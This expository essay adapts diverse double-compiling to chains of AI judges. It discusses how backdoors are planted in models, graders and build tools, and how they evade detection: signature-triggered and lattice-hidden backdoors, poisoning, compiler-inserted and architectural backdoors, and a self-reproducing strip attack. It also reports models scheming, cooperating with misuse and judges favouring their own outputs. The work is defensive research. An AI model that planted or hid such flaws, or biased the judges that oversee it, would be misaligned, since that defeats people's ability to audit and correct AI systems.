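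Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine DDC. They studied programs whose authors were all trying to meet the same specification, whereas DDC looks for a compiler that someone deliberately built to do something else. A self-reproducing attack takes clever programming, so it is extremely unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident.

For AI judges, this reply holds only for planted flaws. Two lineages can separately develop a preference for long answers without any clever programming. How often judges from different developers make the same mistakes has to be measured.

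### The double build on a small chain

In the invented chain from the opening section, J1's verdicts trained J2, and J3 then received weights, outputs and verdicts from J2. K is another developer's judge, with no input from any of them. To test J3, the tester would proceed as follows:

1. J2′ = train(recipe of J2, K). Training starts from the same base model and human examples as before, but K supplies the verdicts that J1 used to supply.
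2. J3′ = train(recipe of J3, J2′). The new judge starts from the weights of J2′ and learns from its outputs and verdicts.
3. Compare J3′ with J3.

In the second step, J2′ must replace J2 in all three roles. If the tester replaced only the verdicts and kept J2's weights, a flaw in those weights would pass into J3′, and J3 and J3′ might then agree because they shared the flaw. In DDC, neither the suspect nor its parent runs during the two compilations. Equivalently, J1, J2 and J3 must contribute nothing to the rebuild.

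Suppose someone planted in J1 a preference for answers containing a rare phrase, and J1 passed it to J2, which passed it to J3. J2′ would not pick up the preference from K's verdicts, so it could not pass it to J3′. Given two equally good answers, only one of which contained the phrase, J3 would nearly always choose that one, while J3′ would choose it about half the time. If the preference came from J2's base model instead, both builds would start with it and the double build would not detect it.

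The tester can't expect J3′ and J3 to have identical weights, because training is partly random. A rough substitute for an exact match is to use Wheeler's regeneration check as a control. The tester repeats J3's original training several times, with J2 as the parent, and counts how often the copies disagree with J3. If the copies disagree with J3 on 5 items in 100 and J3′ disagrees on 12, chance in training probably doesn't explain all 12 disagreements.

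The rest might come from J3's ancestry or from K's own preferences. Repeating the double build with another unrelated judge in K's place would help show which. If the two rebuilt successors agree with each other on the disputed items but not with J3, then J3's ancestry is the more likely cause.

Comparing verdicts will still miss a flaw if no test item contains its trigger. Even then, J3′ would be free of any flaw that came only from J1's verdicts, so a developer might simply use J3′ instead of J3. Wheeler warns against relying on this shortcut alone for compilers, because the trusted compiler would then have to be perfectly protected. When the trusted compiler is used as a separate check, an attacker has to corrupt two compilers and the processes that build them.

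### What an attacker would have to do

Wheeler also points out that an attacker can escape detection by DDC only by making at least one of its assumptions false. An attacker who controlled the test could let it finish and then replace the rebuilt compiler with the suspect one. If the tester protects the process, one of the attacker's best remaining options is to corrupt the trusted compiler as well. The second corruption has to affect the test in exactly the same way as the first, because any difference would cause a mismatch.

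The tester may not have chosen a trusted compiler yet, so the attacker has to corrupt many candidates in advance. Each one has to corrupt its own successors, so that the attack persists, and the other candidates, so that none of them can expose it. With ten candidates, the attacker needs 10 attacks on a compiler's own successors and 90 on other candidates.

The tester, by contrast, has to protect only the compiler or compilers used in the test, and can even write one and keep it secret. Wheeler notes that this gives the defender the advantage, whereas in most security problems the defender has to protect many components and the attacker needs to break only one or a few.

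If an attacker has planted the same flaw in four of ten unrelated judges and the tester picks one at random, the chance of picking a corrupted judge is 40 percent. If the tester picks two, the chance that both are corrupted is 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13 percent. With three, the chance that all are corrupted is about 3 percent. These figures assume that one clean judge is enough to start an investigation and that the test items include the flaw's trigger.

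An unrelated judge is useful because the content of a planted flaw is arbitrary. Compiling C would not lead a second compiler to accept the password `codenih`, just as grading essays would not lead a second judge to reward a secret phrase. The same reasoning applies to a model trying to influence its successors, since it would also have to influence other developers' judges.

Random choice and secrecy make an attacker do extra work, but a spontaneous flaw has no attacker. If similar training text has given all ten judges the same preference, neither measure helps. Shared text could also make it easier to plant a flaw in several judges, because their developers may collect the same poisoned web page. Keeping a judge secret would not protect it if it was trained on that page.

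### Why the checking judge can be weaker

Wheeler suggests that a trusted compiler might exist only to check a more widely used one. A simple compiler with few optimisations is easier to verify and perhaps even to prove correct. The checking judge could likewise be small, slow or old. An old judge whose weights were fixed before the suspect lineage began can't have learned anything from that lineage.

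A less accurate judge can still expose a strong flaw in a more accurate one, because the two disagree noticeably more often on the items that trigger the flaw. Suppose each item has one right answer and one wrong one. On ordinary items, J3 picks the right answer 90 percent of the time and K 80 percent. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 percent of these items. On items with the trigger, J3 picks the wrong answer 95 percent of the time, while K is as accurate as before, so they disagree on 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77 percent.

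However, K must be able to understand the material. If it can only guess, it disagrees with J3 on half of the items whether or not they contain the trigger, so disagreement no longer helps reveal the trigger. Similarly, a trusted compiler must support every language feature used in the parent compiler's source.

A weak judge is better suited to giving a second opinion than to taking part in a double build. In a double build, K's mistakes become part of the training signal for J2′ and may carry over into J3′. A slow trusted compiler, by contrast, does not make the finished compiler slow, because the finished compiler gets its behaviour from its source code.

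*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) offers some early evidence that small judges can be useful. At the time, developers commonly used one large model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to grade other models. Researchers at the AI company Cohere replaced it with a panel of three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

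In one experiment, the judges decided whether an answer contained the information in a reference answer. The researchers compared their verdicts with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
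|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did on all three question sets, although Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. Part of GPT-4's weakness came from its instructions, since its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when the researchers told it not to overthink. Verga and colleagues suspected that it had been drawing on background knowledge when it only had to compare two texts. The task was easy, and the researchers left open whether panels would do as well at grading mathematics or reasoning.

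### Panels and how they count votes

Verga and colleagues also used several model families because judges tend to favour their own. On one set of questions, each judge scored its own answers more generously, relative to human annotators, than any other judge did. In a ranking of chatbots, GPT-4 put another version of GPT-4 second, although human votes had put it fourth. The panel's ranking was closer to the human one.

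An unrelated judge can help to expose this favouritism even though nobody planted it, because each family favours a different set of answers. Diversity therefore helps against some spontaneous flaws too, as long as they differ between lineages. Grading more items with the same judge reduces random error but leaves a consistent bias in place.

Running all three models in the panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than running GPT-4. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but researchers still use panels of this kind.

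*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records, with four scores for each output. This required more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for medical experts, so the study used a panel of AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, from three different developers, scored the outputs independently and blind to which model had written them. Their scores agreed so closely that choosing between the mean and the median made little difference.

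The panel was nonetheless consistently stricter than human experts. The researchers could detect and correct this bias only because they also had 300 scores from expert panels. Agreement among the three developers' judges did not rule out a bias across the panel.

How much one clean judge helps depends on how the panel combines its verdicts. In DDC, one mismatch is enough to start an investigation. In a panel of three that takes the average or the majority, two corrupted judges can override a clean one, and the defender loses most of the advantage.

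AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes the same problem with ordinary errors. The judges it tested recognised more than 96 percent of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25 percent of incorrect ones. High overall accuracy can hide this when most outputs are correct. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a judge with rates of 96 and 25 percent is right about 92 percent of the time but still approves three-quarters of the errors.

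AICET found that majority voting helped only marginally and proposed letting a minority of judges veto an output. Suppose three judges each catch 25 percent of errors and wrongly reject 4 percent of correct outputs, independently of one another. A majority vote would catch about 16 percent of errors, fewer than one judge alone. Letting any one judge veto an output would catch about 58 percent of errors, but would also reject about 12 percent of correct outputs.

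*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies the strictest such rule, which accepts a model's database query only if every judge on a committee approves it. It measures how acceptance changes with committee size and which committees guard best against the failures of particular models. A unanimity rule fits the logic of DDC better than an average does, because an attacker has to get every judge to approve a bad output.

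### Developers testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic simultaneously assessed the alignment of each other's models. Both relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests. The exchange is a prominent example of developers seeking a second opinion from outside their own lineage, though it examined models in general rather than judges in particular.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were strong at following a developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's requests. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

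The most instructive results about judges come from the tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 variations, and scored the replies with an automatic grader. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of this gap came from grading errors, which affected every model but were more common for the Claude models.

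Typically, the grader mistook a tactful redirection for compliance. In one test, a landlord who despised old people, disabled people and families with babies asked what to tell prospective tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused bluntly, but failed Opus 4, which had listed only lawful criteria, such as credit history and references, to apply equally to all applicants.

The grader was one of OpenAI's own tools, so it probably came from a different lineage than Claude. If so, its errors resemble the innocent mismatches in Wheeler's test of the Tiny C Compiler, where there was a real difference but no attack. An unrelated judge may misread an unfamiliar style, and people then have to find out which side is at fault. OpenAI calls building fully reliable graders "a fundamentally hard problem".

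In Anthropic's half of the exchange, agents based on Claude audited OpenAI's models, so the auditor came from a different lineage. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary, reports that no model showed egregious misalignment. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved more worryingly than comparable Claude models, particularly in cooperating with misuse. But o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, which simple favouritism by a Claude-based auditor would not explain.

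Both companies also found that models which reason step by step before answering resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The finding concerned both companies' models, and each company reached it with its own tools, so a quirk of one developer's tests is less likely to explain it.

Later tests have covered more developers, though not always as an exchange. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to provoke harmful behaviour by AI agents, using at least 14 models from six developers: Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. If one developer's model graded all of these simulations, it was an outside judge only for the other five developers' models. The results for its own developer's models would most need a second opinion.

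None of these tests was a double build. OpenAI, for example, queried the Claude models through a public interface that returned their replies, not their weights or training recipes. A double build would not require rival companies to share these either, because the developer of a suspect judge already has that judge's recipe and often its parent's too. The developer could get an unrelated judge's verdicts through the same kind of interface and run both rounds of training itself. Outsiders would then have to trust its report of the result, whereas anyone with a compiler's source code can repeat DDC.

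## The case that the compiler remedy does not carry over to trained models

A double build of a judge copies the steps of diverse double-compiling (DDC), but Wheeler's proofs cover those steps only if the source code determines what the compiler does, every faithful build of the parent gives the same output, and the tester compares the results exactly. Trained models do not fully meet any of these conditions. A judge also receives an endless variety of inputs, whereas DDC involves only one pair of source files. Recent research partly closes these gaps, mainly by making it possible to repeat a training run exactly, but this helps less than one might expect.

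### A recipe does not settle what a judge prefers

The C language definition specifies what a C program should do, so a compiler's translation of the program can be accurate or inaccurate. No such definition specifies what a training recipe should produce, and the developer learns what the resulting judge prefers only by following the recipe and testing the judge. Wheeler's first proof assumes that the trusted compiler translates the parent's source accurately. This assumption has no clear counterpart for judges, because nobody can say what it would mean for K to translate J2's recipe accurately.

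*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) makes a similar point about software licences. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code, which is useful because the source determines the executable. A language model's weights depend on the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the hardware. If a developer publishes only some of these, nobody else can rebuild the model or even check that the published weights came from the published procedure.

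The parent judge is also an input to an AI judge's training, and it weakens the comparison with compilers more than any other input does. In DDC, the trusted compiler's peculiarities no longer affect the output of the second compilation, whereas a parent judge's peculiarities are part of what its successor learns. Suppose J1 and K are both honest and have the same instruction to reward clear answers, but J1 favours short sentences and K favours worked examples. J2 and J2′ will learn different preferences and may pass them on to J3 and J3′, so two honest builds will normally produce a mismatch.

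The developer could try to avoid this by storing every verdict J1 gave and treating the stored verdicts as part of the recipe. A rebuild would then no longer depend on which judge is used as the parent. But the stored verdicts contain J1's flaw, so the rebuild would reproduce the flaw and could match without exposing it. DDC likewise doesn't detect malicious code in the parent compiler's source. Fresh verdicts from K could expose the flaw, but a rebuild that used them couldn't be expected to match. DDC avoids this problem because two correct compilers give the parent's source the same meaning.

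### Repeating a training run exactly

Even with the same recipe and the same parent judge, two training runs usually end with different weights. Computers store the numbers used in training with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware.

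*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further causes of differences between training runs. Some processors round once where others round twice, different chips produce different random numbers from the same seed (starting value), and changing the number of machines can change the order of the training data. Most training software offers a deterministic mode, but it makes a run repeatable only on the same kind of machine.

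A judge's verdicts can vary too. Hatta says the company Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's answer to a prompt can depend on how many other requests the processor handles at the same time, since this changes the order of additions. The company removed the variation and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but this cut the model's throughput by about 61.5 percent. The SGLang team reduced the loss to about 34 percent and helped to extend the method to reinforcement learning. If the parent judge gives its verdicts while a new judge is being trained, repeating that training exactly also requires removing this variation.

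Three projects from 2026 show that exact repetition is possible for models of moderate size. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained a language model with every operation in a fixed order and every random number determined only by the seed and its position in the sequence. The run took 29.5 days on 48 processors, which is too long for one auditor to repeat, but many auditors can each replay individual steps on ordinary computers and compare the results with the published record.

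*ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), reproduced bit for bit all 2,100 steps it evaluated. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) relies mostly on fingerprints, short summaries of the weights after each update, but an auditor also replays a random selection of updates. A dishonest update must either show up in the fingerprint or change many weights at once, and changes to many weights are easier for the replays to catch.

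| Project | Models | What auditors check | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch | any step, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware | about 5 times the usual cost |
| *ReplayAudit* | 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned | selected steps, bit for bit | about 9 to 13 percent more time per step |
| Liu and Sharma | 100 million to 2 billion parameters | fingerprints of all updates, exact replay of some | at most 19 percent more time |

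These methods restore determinism, which makes Wheeler's regeneration check possible again. They can reveal that a developer used undeclared data, which matters because a few poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. They could also let outsiders verify part of a developer's report on a double build, but in Liu and Sharma's practical version this works only if the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the records.

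Thompson's corrupted compiler passed the regeneration check, and a judge with an inherited flaw would likewise pass these audits, because the verdicts it learned the flaw from are part of the declared record. An auditor who knows every training example still doesn't know what the model learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit does not remove biases, but they go too far in writing that it makes an auditor "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Exact arithmetic makes training repeatable, but it doesn't make K's build match J1's. If the two judges disagree about a single pair of answers, their builds will have different weights.

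Hatta also thinks that requiring full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model would be unrealistic at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and rebuilding only samples of larger runs. For AI systems that rewrite their own training code, Hatta says that keeping each new version verifiable is an open research problem. Where exact repetition is infeasible, Hatta proposes a "reproducibility budget", which specifies how far two results may differ and the statistical test used to decide whether they are close enough.

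### Comparing training runs statistically

A method close to DDC already uses such a test. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a client who pays a cloud provider to train a model and fears the provider will add a backdoor. The client divides the training into short stretches and also sends randomly chosen stretches to several other providers. All the providers start from the same weights and follow the same instructions. The client measures how far apart the resulting models are. Models from honest providers should form a cluster, and a model that was also trained on a backdoor should fall outside it.

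In one test, half of the providers were malicious and each inserted a different backdoor. The method correctly identified 99.6 percent of them. Like DDC, it requires no prior knowledge of what a backdoor looks like, and it worked with as few as three providers.

The result depends on conditions that a double build lacks. Jia and colleagues keep the stretches short so that chance, the only source of difference between their honest providers, has little time to make honest models diverge. A double build involves two complete training runs and deliberately changes the parent judge. Every provider in their method also starts a stretch from the same weights, so a flaw already in those weights is common to all the results and the comparison doesn't reveal it. The method therefore detects tampering during the current training, but not a flaw inherited from an earlier model. It also assumes that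 some providers are honest and that the malicious ones neither collude nor use the same backdoor.

### One pair of inputs or an open range

Wheeler points out that only one pair of inputs matters in DDC, the source code of the parent compiler and of the compiler under test. He contrasts this with Knight and Leveson's experiment on independently written programs, which used a million test inputs to represent about twenty years of operation. DDC needs only one pair because two identical files behave identically on every input, including untested ones.

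A tester of AI judges can't rely on finding identical files, so they have to compare the judges' verdicts item by item, using a test set that includes the trigger. An invented example shows how much testing this can take.

Suppose that honest judges from different lineages disagree on 15 percent of items. J3 has a planted flaw and approves 98 percent of the bad items that bear its trigger, while K rejects 90 percent of them. If their verdicts on these items are independent, J3 and K disagree on

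0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 88.4 percent

of them, which is 73.4 percentage points above the honest rate. If a share f of all test items are bad items bearing the trigger, the overall disagreement rate therefore rises by 0.734f.

Chance also moves the measured rate. With n items, its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is √(0.15 × 0.85 / n). For the excess to be three standard errors, the tester needs

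n = 9 × 0.15 × 0.85 / (0.734f)²

| Share of items with the trigger | Excess disagreement, in percentage points | Items needed | Of these, items with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07 | about 2.1 million | about 2,100 |
| 1% | 0.7 | about 21,000 | about 210 |
| 5% | 3.7 | about 850 | about 43 |

These figures assume that the tester knows the honest rate exactly. If the tester has to estimate it from an equally large sample of honest verdicts, the required number of items doubles. A small systematic error is worse, because testing more items does not correct it. If the true honest rate is 15.1 percent and the tester believes it is 15, the error is larger than the excess in the first row. Reading the disagreements would be slow, because in the first row only about 6 in 1,000 of them involve the trigger.

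### Test items that provoke the trigger

The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of f, so making the trigger fifty times as common reduces that number 2,500-fold. A tester can try to make the trigger more common in the test set by red teaming, which means deliberately looking for inputs that cause bad behaviour, or by trigger inversion, which means searching for patterns that switch on the suspected behaviour, often using the model's weights. If every test item contained the trigger, a handful would reveal the flaw in the example.

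Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker can make such searches hopeless. A backdoor has a rule for which inputs trigger it. If the trigger is a single phrase, a defender can block it, but a more complex rule may allow endless triggers, so the defender has to recover the rule itself. Kaneko proves that an attacker who plants the rule only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot keep it cryptographically secret from a defender who has the model's weights and enough examples of triggers and non-triggers.

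The proof is that if training on labelled examples installs the rule in a model, a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises the triggers. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will not install it. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko hid a secret key in the rule. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the key was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when learning it amounted to solving a standard cryptographic problem.

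The theorem also covers poisoned preferences that pass through a reward model, which is close to how one judge's verdicts train another. Kaneko does not discuss chains of judges, but the result suggests that a flaw that reaches J2 only through J1's verdicts can't be cryptographically hidden in this way.

The defender still needs the labelled examples, which access to the weights does not supply. Kaneko notes that an attacker can make triggers rare or disguise them. In practice, examples come from red teaming or from investigating past incidents. The theorem shows that a defender who has seen enough triggers can work out the rule, but finding those triggers may be as hard as in the first row of the table.

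### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Kaneko's theorem does not apply when an attacker writes a backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that backdoors planted in these ways can be hidden much better. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants tiny changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantee approval.

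Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor changes the verdict, and otherwise the model behaves exactly as before.

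A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient procedure can reverse, where "efficient" means that the running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

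Applied to a judge, this construction makes a second opinion useless. In the sample-size example, f would be practically zero, and K would show no excess disagreement however many items the tester tried. Recovering triggers after an incident would not help the tester make new ones, because seeing valid signatures does not enable anyone to forge others.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that further training need not remove a backdoor. They can convert any neural network into one that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A developer would probably notice if fine-tuning had no effect, so this extreme version would be hard to use on a judge that its maker keeps training.

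### Looking inside the models

Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights, so comparing two models' internals might reveal it even though queries can't. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares the internals of models with different designs. A crosscoder is a small additional network that learns a common set of features for both models. Features are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper's crosscoder reserves some features for each model alone, so that differences stand out.

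Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without specifying in advance what to look for, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. When they strengthened these features, the models' answers changed accordingly.

The crosscoder replaces DDC's yes-or-no comparison with a list of differences that people can investigate, and the two models' weights need not match. But the list also includes differences that have nothing to do with tampering. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, the new crosscoder found more of the concepts unique to one model than earlier versions did, but it generally raised more false alarms. Its results on real models can't be checked this way, because the models' concepts aren't known in advance.

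The crosscoder also learns only from activity on its training text, about 100 million pairs of tokens in these experiments. If none of that text contains the trigger, the crosscoder would probably not learn a feature that only the trigger activates. Developers can also try to identify a model's traits from its weights without a comparison model.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some simple networks, even full access to the weights and training data is not enough to detect a backdoor. The first layer of these networks consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The researchers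 call this a proof of concept, and modern language models are far more complicated, with layers that all change during training.

The construction nonetheless exposes a gap in verified training. An auditor could confirm that the developer used the right method and data, and still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require the client to supply the random numbers, the developer to prove that they are genuine, or several servers to generate them jointly. Donaghy and colleagues narrow the gap by deriving all the random numbers from one published seed, but someone still has to choose the seed fairly.

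### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor even if detecting it is impossible. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and has the program compute 20 + 57 = 77 and 30 − 57 = 73, then 77 + 73 = 50. The random number cancels out, so the answer is right if all three steps are. Each step fails about 15 percent of the time, so the result is right at least 55 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most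 common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong when it adds them directly.

The researchers prove that similar methods can neutralise backdoors in trained models, including undetectable ones, without access to the weights. But the correct answers must have a suitable mathematical structure, as addition does. The proofs cover answers that lie close to a linear or polynomial function, and yes-or-no answers that a few simple patterns largely determine, as in a shallow decision tree. The researchers also show that no method can work without some assumption of this kind. Nobody knows of such a structure for whether an essay is persuasive or advice is safe, so these methods do not yet help with most of what AI judges do.

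For a judge, switching to the rebuilt J3′ remains another way to remove an undetected flaw, including a signature check that someone wrote into J2's weights.

### Flaws added after training

A judge can acquire a flaw even if nobody tampered with its training or weights. Before using a model, developers often run it through a compiler that turns its computations into efficient instructions for a particular processor. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a compiler that adds a backdoor at this stage. The backdoor worked every time the trigger was present and had no effect on other inputs. The trigger for text was a pattern that doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

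Audits of the data, the training run or the weights can't reveal this backdoor, because it is in none of them. In *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers present the attack as a combination of Thompson's idea and their earlier work on manipulating the order of training data. They conclude that a trustworthy model needs a verified origin for every part of the process, including the software tools.

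Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, group ImpNet with backdoors in a model's architecture, the arrangement of its computations. In one experiment they review, such a backdoor still worked 96.2 percent of the time after researchers reset all the weights and retrained the model on clean data, while the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in the weights fell below 2 percent. Inspecting the architecture can reveal simple cases, but Childress and colleagues found no practical defence that works at scale. A double build would not help if the malicious architecture was part of the judge's recipe.

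DDC is better suited to ImpNet than to any flaw that arises in training, because a compiler for models is an ordinary program with source code. A tester could use DDC to check that the compiler's executable corresponds to its source, have reviewers read the source, and then recompile the judge. This would catch a corrupted copy of the compiler, but not malicious code that a contributor had added to the compiler's source and reviewers had missed, which is another route that Clifford and colleagues describe.

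## The case for rebuilding from a small trusted starting point

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) compares one opaque executable with another, and its AI counterparts do the same with opaque judges. A third view is that a chain of tools needs a starting point small enough for people to read, from which they can rebuild everything else. Janneke (2023), in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, calls the trusting-trust attack "only a symptom of an incomplete or missing bootstrap story". If people can always rebuild a compiler from source, they never have to rely on someone else's executable.

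### A system built from 357 bytes

To build a Linux distribution (an operating system and its programs) from source, developers need a compiler and other tools that already run. They call this starting set the binary seed. According to the manual for Guix, a Linux distribution and package manager, Guix's traditional seed was about 250 MB and nearly impossible to audit.

In 2023 the Guix developers replaced the compilers in that seed with hex0, a 357-byte program, and more than 22,000 packages are now built up from it. Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips comments, and writes one byte for each pair. In the line `58 # POP_EAX`, for instance, it converts the 58 to a byte and skips the comment, which tells the reader which processor instruction the byte stands for.

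Hex0's source is a text file of this kind, which lists the program byte by byte. The Guix developers therefore count the executable as source. Hex0 can compile itself, so a malicious copy could in principle reproduce itself, but a one-line command using two standard text-processing tools can do the same conversion. *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, an independent review, also reproduces hex0's output with a program in Brainfuck, a language with eight commands.

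Each tool then serves to build a slightly more capable one.

| Tool | What it translates |
|---|---|
| hex0 | pairs of hexadecimal digits |
| hex1, hex2 | the same, with labels for places in the code |
| M0 | a minimal assembly language |
| cc_x86 | a small subset of C |
| M2-Planet | a larger subset of C |
| GNU Mes | enough C to build a version of the Tiny C Compiler |
| Tiny C Compiler | most of standard C, including old versions of GCC |
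| GCC | full C and, in later versions, C++ |

The first tools, up to M2-Planet, come from the stage0-posix project, which describes its seed as even smaller, at 256 bytes. The live-bootstrap project carries the chain further. In its 2024 list of steps, GCC 13.1.0 was step 146 of 154.

The route is long because newer tools depend on one another. GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, so live-bootstrap builds version 4.7.4, the last one written in C, before newer ones. It also builds eight successive versions of Python, because each one contains files that an earlier version has to generate.

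The 357 bytes do not include everything that runs during the build. Janneke notes that Guix still used a 25 MiB program to direct the first builds, and that the Linux kernel remained an open problem. By default, live-bootstrap starts the computer from a tiny seed that compiles a simple kernel. That kernel runs the early steps until the tools can build Fiwix, a small clone of an old Linux, and finally Linux itself. The count still excludes the hardware and its firmware, and the live-bootstrap developers acknowledge that someone has to prepare the files on another system.

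paulj (2024), in *Very cool*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, objects that such projects confirm Thompson's point, since most people have neither the skill nor the time to carry them out. That is true, but not everyone has to. If the builds are reproducible, a few people can repeat them independently and publish hashes for everyone else to compare. Those other users then rely on several strangers who would all have to lie in the same way.

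### A flaw carried by a tool that never sees source code

Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that tools other than compilers can carry a self-reproducing flaw. They used strip, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished executables and neither reads nor writes source code.

They put one tampered copy of strip into the seed of the distribution NixOS, which then contained about twenty ready-made programs, and changed no source code or build instructions. During the bootstrap, the build tools compile a new strip from clean source. The old strip then processes the new executable as part of routine clean-up, and the tampered copy adds its hidden code during this step. The new strip later does the same to its own replacement. The finished build environment no longer referred to the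 seed, but its strip still contained the hidden code.

The researchers then built a complete graphical installer. Of the 3,791 programs they could start from the command line, 3,790 displayed the harmless message they had chosen as a payload. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions disable `strip`. The infected programs were written in several programming languages, every package built successfully, and no functional test failed.

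Unlike Thompson's attack, this one can't be stopped by an innocent edit to the source code, because the tampered strip recognises itself by its file name and modifies finished files.

DDC would not expose the flaw if the tester used the same strip program in the original build and the rebuild, because the hidden code would enter both executables and they would match. Wheeler's proof still holds, since it assumes that the tools used in the test are trustworthy, and strip is one of those tools. Rebuilding the system from the same seed and comparing the results would miss the flaw for the same reason.

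Malka and colleagues give three conditions for a tool to carry such a flaw:

- The bootstrap uses the tool before building it from source.
- An old copy of the tool modifies the new copy.
- The new copy later takes over the same job.

The NixOS build directly calls nearly forty utilities. Among them, they found one more that meets all three conditions, patchelf, which changes where programs look for their libraries. Two tools that copy files into place, install and cp, could plausibly carry the attack. Most of the others, such as tools that unpack archives, do not normally modify finished executables.

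The attack needed a large seed to hide in. According to a participant in the forum thread *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, NixOS developers merged a full-source bootstrap in January 2026. The version that Malka and colleagues attacked still used the old seed. According to a developer in NixOS's public chat *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), the bootstrap now needs only four things besides source code: the hardware and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program that runs Nix builds, and the stage0 seed. The demonstration is therefore a reason to shrink the seed and a warning that its size in bytes measures only part of what people have to trust.

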